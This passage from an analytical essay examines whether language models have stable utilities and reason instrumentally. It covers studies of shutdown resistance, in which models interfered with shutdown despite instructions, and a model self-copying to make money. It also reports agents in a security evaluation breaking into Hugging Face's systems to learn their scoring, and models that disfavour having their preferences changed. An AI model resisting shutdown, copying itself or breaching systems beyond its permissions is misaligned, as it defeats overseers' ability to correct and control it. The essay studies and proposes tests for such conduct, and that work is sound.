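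Ford and colleagues looked for the single set of dollar values that best fit all of a model's average answers. They found large, persistent discrepancies, particularly between the two kinds of question, and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the model's judgements.

These results are compatible with the good fits that Mazeika and colleagues obtained. In the hotel example, both methods rank Y above X, so a test based only on which room is better would not reveal the disagreement. The methods disagree about the spacing between utilities, which determines which risks an agent will take. Suppose we inferred utilities of 1, 2 and 5 for the pi machine from one kind of question, and 1, 4 and 5 from another. We would predict that it seeks the second computer at any credence above 0.25 in the first case, but only above 0.75 in the second. For any credence in between,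 the prediction would depend on which kind of question we had used.

The study is limited because the models were judging on behalf of someone else, and a model might estimate a stranger's tastes inconsistently but still have consistent preferences of its own. The study is therefore better evidence against a method of measuring preferences than against the idea that models have stable ones.

### Preferences that do not affect effort

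A model might answer questionnaires with perfect consistency without acting on those answers. To predict its behaviour from fitted utilities, we need to know whether it will do anything to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven newer models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among outcomes such as saving a certain number of lives in a given country or adopting a policy. The utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and never below 88.9%.

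Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third, with everything else unchanged. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome was attached to which.

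| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won | Clear effects, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Urging to do well, or none | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The first row is what we would expect from chance. The other two rows show that the models could write better and that the judges could tell when they did, so the null result isn't due to an insensitive test.

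An expected utility maximiser could still behave this way if it didn't believe in the sponsor, or thought that extra effort would hardly change its chance of winning. Another experiment counts against this explanation. When the prize went to a harmful cause, the models' entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for a competition that funded nothing. A model that disbelieved the promise would have had no reason to write worse. But training models not to help with harmful things could also have made them write worse whenever such things are mentioned, so the experiment doesn't settle what they believed.

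Mazeika and colleagues had more positive results when they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting resembles answering a questionnaire much more than working harder on an essay does. For now, fitted utilities seem to predict a model's other stated choices well but its effort poorly, and theorems about how agents act need evidence about behavior such as effort.

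### Beliefs, plans and patience

Mazeika and colleagues tested how models value lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by the stated probabilities. This was also true when the question didn't state the probabilities. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of its utilities for the individual candidates who might win.

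The second result is more relevant to real decisions, which rarely come with stated probabilities, but a test based on it checks credences and utilities together. Suppose an event could lead to an outcome worth 10 or one worth 0, and a model gives the event a utility of 6. This fits a credence of 0.6 in the better outcome. If the model's stated probability for that outcome is 0.3, then either the stated probability isn't the one its choices reflect or the model doesn't value the event by expected utility. A tester who never asks for the probability could miss the mismatch.

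Two further checks are easy to run. The tester can ask separately for the probability of an event and of its opposite, and see whether they add up to 1. The tester can also supply evidence and see whether the model's *choice* changes accordingly, as the pi machine's did after it saw the warning light. If a system gives the new probability but doesn't use it when choosing, its credences are no use for predicting its behaviour.

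Mazeika and colleagues looked for signs of planning, meaning that models value some situations as means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. Suppose one start leads to the good ending with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.2. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, an agent that values the starts only as means should value them at 7 and 2. Larger models had utilities that fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as ones that made promotion less likely after hard work.

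They take this as evidence that models value some outcomes as means to an end. But a model could have learned from human writing that hard work and promotion are both good, without connecting the two, and that alone would make its utilities fit the realistic probabilities better. A sharper test would be to describe an office where hard work harms a person's chances of promotion and see whether the model's utility for hard work falls. These scenarios also have only two steps, so we can learn little from them about plans that require dozens.

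Turner's theorems use a constant discount factor γ, which didn't fit how the models valued delayed money. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts after delays of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a *hyperbolic* curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. This curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The researchers left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

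An agent that discounts hyperbolically can change its mind just because time passes. Suppose it divides the value of any payment by 1 plus the number of months until it arrives. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 next month, because the $1,500 is worth only $750 to it now. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth about $77 and $107, so it prefers the $1,500. Once that year has passed, it will take the $1,000 instead. With a constant discount factor γ, the extra year would shrink both values in the same proportion, so the preference would never reverse.

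If an AI system really discounted hyperbolically, we would need to know whether it was sophisticated or resolute before we could predict its long plans. Thornley's result about patience would also be harder to apply, because no single γ would describe the system's patience. However, people discount hyperbolically too, so a language model that has learned to answer questions about money as people do would produce the same curve, whatever it did when carrying out a long task.

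### One behaviour with several explanations

Studies of behaviour don't rely on what models say they prefer, but they raise a different problem. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compares models trained directly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful results, with models trained mainly on people's ratings of their answers. The researchers suspected that the first kind would be more prone to pursue instrumental goals. They describe a model that was told to make money and turned to copying itself.

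Bostrom and Omohundro predicted behavior like self-copying. But the two kinds of model can differ in skill, instructions and habits as well as in how they were rewarded, so a difference in self-copying doesn't show that only one of them reasons from its goals.

The best-known dispute of this kind is about shutdown. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working, sometimes despite being told to allow it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, replied that the models had been given two conflicting tasks and had to guess which mattered more. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made clear that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance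 disappeared in their tests.

This reply concerns the last of the five checks. A model with conflicting instructions has to decide what its user wants, which isn't the decision in Thornley's theorem about the button. The reply suggests that the model's goal came from its instructions and that clearer instructions could replace it. A model with a final goal of its own that required survival would have had a reason to resist even with clearer instructions. The reply doesn't rule out means-end reasoning, since a model that took finishing the problems to be its main task may have reasoned correctly that it had to stay on.

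A more recent incident raises the same difficulty. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how they were being scored. Good's theorem would lead us to expect that learning how the scoring works is useful to an agent that wants a high score, if the information is easy to get. But an agent could also look for the scoring rules out of habit, because doing so had been rewarded in training, even when a high score no longer served any of its goals.

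Such behaviour could come from at least four sources: means-end reasoning, instructions, a habit learned in training, or imitation of stories about machines in the model's training text. Seeing the behaviour once does little to show which source is responsible, because any of them could produce it. A single system also cannot confirm or refute a claim about what two-thirds of goals would favour, because it is only one case and its goals were not drawn at random.

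### Varying the goal

A tester can separate these explanations by changing the goal and keeping the situation the same. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment does this by changing what success would bring about while keeping the task the same. For shutdown, suppose a model has solved two of ten problems when it learns that its computer is about to shut down. It can change the shutdown settings, which would take a little time. The tester runs this same scene with three different goals.

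| Explanation | Goal is to solve all ten | Goal is to solve the first two, which are done | Goal is to have the computer off within the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means-end reasoning | Blocks shutdown if the attempt seems worthwhile | Leaves the settings alone | Lets the shutdown happen, or helps |
| Habit of removing obstacles | Blocks shutdown | Blocks shutdown | Blocks shutdown |
| Imitation of stories | Blocks shutdown if the scene resembles a story | The same | The same |

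The version with the second goal is the most informative. Suppose we give means-end reasoning and habit a probability of 0.5 each, and think a model would block the shutdown in this version with probability 0.1 if it were reasoning and 0.8 if it were acting from habit. If it does block the shutdown, our probability for means-end reasoning should fall to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.4), or about 0.11.

Two more variations test whether the model's behaviour comes from imitating stories or from its instructions. In the first, the tester replaces dramatic language about shutdown with a dull notice that the session will close. This should change the model's behaviour if it is imitating stories, but not if it is reasoning about its task. In the second, the tester states which instruction takes priority. A model whose goal comes from its instructions should follow that instruction.

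The tester can also vary the odds. Suppose the system has time to solve two more problems before the shutdown, or can spend that time trying to prevent it. If the attempt succeeds, the system can solve all eight that remain. An agent that maximizes the expected number of problems it solves should make the attempt only if its credence in success is above 0.25. If the system stops trying when its chances fall below roughly that level, that is much better evidence that an expected utility model fits it than any number of attempts at the same odds. A habit of resisting shutdown could also weaken when an attempt looks hopeless, but there is no particular reason to expect it to weaken near 0.25, or to expect that threshold to move when the tester changes how many problems remain.

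### Can we treat trained goals as random?

A system that passes the other checks has stable preferences and reasons from them. To predict its behaviour without knowing those preferences, we still need a probability distribution over its possible goals. Critics of the random-goal model think that training makes the model's distribution the wrong one to use.

Mazeika and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. They found that larger models had more similar utilities, and they suspect overlapping training text is the cause. If the utilities were independent random draws, they would not have become more alike as models grew.

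Correlation between systems' goals affects a prediction about many systems more than a prediction about one. Suppose we have 30 systems, and each has a 2/3 chance of a goal that favours avoiding shutdown. If their goals are independent, we should expect about 20 to avoid it. If they all share one goal, there is a 2/3 chance that all 30 avoid it and a 1/3 chance that none does. The probability for any given system is the same in both cases, but in the second we can't count on some of the systems to restrain the others.

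The fitted utilities also had patterns that symmetric distributions leave out. The researchers labelled outcomes by how much power they would give an AI and whether that power was coercive. Larger models tended to rank coercive power low, though some capable models were exceptions. Most models, whatever their size, ranked non-coercive power moderately high. Larger models also tended to give low utility to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, especially when those preferences were strong. This fits the claim about goal preservation, but as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that any model actively resists having its values changed.

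Thorstad thinks that counting goals tells us little without assumptions about training, but he sees grounds for optimism in language models. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The answer shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, which matters because some older worries depended on a machine taking its instructions literally. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do, since Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated preferences didn't carry over to their effort on a task.

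Defenders of the random-goal model can point out that training often produces goals nobody intended. Thorstad himself describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a place with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He replies that such examples tend to involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of error needed for a catastrophe. His point about simple systems is less convincing for stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, which its developers presumably didn't intend.

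But an unintended goal need not be random. The agent that collected keys learned a goal closely related to its training, and we would not have expected it to learn an arbitrary one, such as moving a distant star to the left. We partly know what goals training produces, so a better model holds that knowledge fixed and treats only the remaining possibilities symmetrically.

A little knowledge of the right kind can change the result a great deal. If we learn that the earlier agent, which can be off or end up at x or y, likes x less than being off, three of the six possible preference orders remain. Being off is best in two of them, so the probability that the agent avoids shutdown falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

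Learning about outcomes one at a time hardly helps when there are more of them. Suppose an agent can end up switched off or in any of 99 other end states, 90 of which involve taking control from people.

| What we know about the agent | Probability that being off is best |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% |
| It likes one of the 90 less than being off | 2% |
| It likes all 90 less than being off | 91% |

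The last row requires knowing that the agent dislikes a whole *kind* of outcome. This supports Thorstad's emphasis on learning general features, but the result also depends heavily on whether the dislike extends to cases the agent has never met. If we give probability c to the dislike covering all 90 outcomes, and otherwise treat the agent's goals as random, being off is more likely than not to be best only if c is above about 0.54.

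Critics of the random-goal model therefore need evidence that what a system learned in training carries over to new situations, while its defenders need a reason to doubt this. Bales thinks research on current systems may help here if future systems are developed from them, though he recommends using several models of an AI system and not fully trusting any of them. A useful experiment would give AI systems that rank coercive power low in a questionnaire an unfamiliar task where coercion would raise their score, and measure how many points they give up to avoid it.
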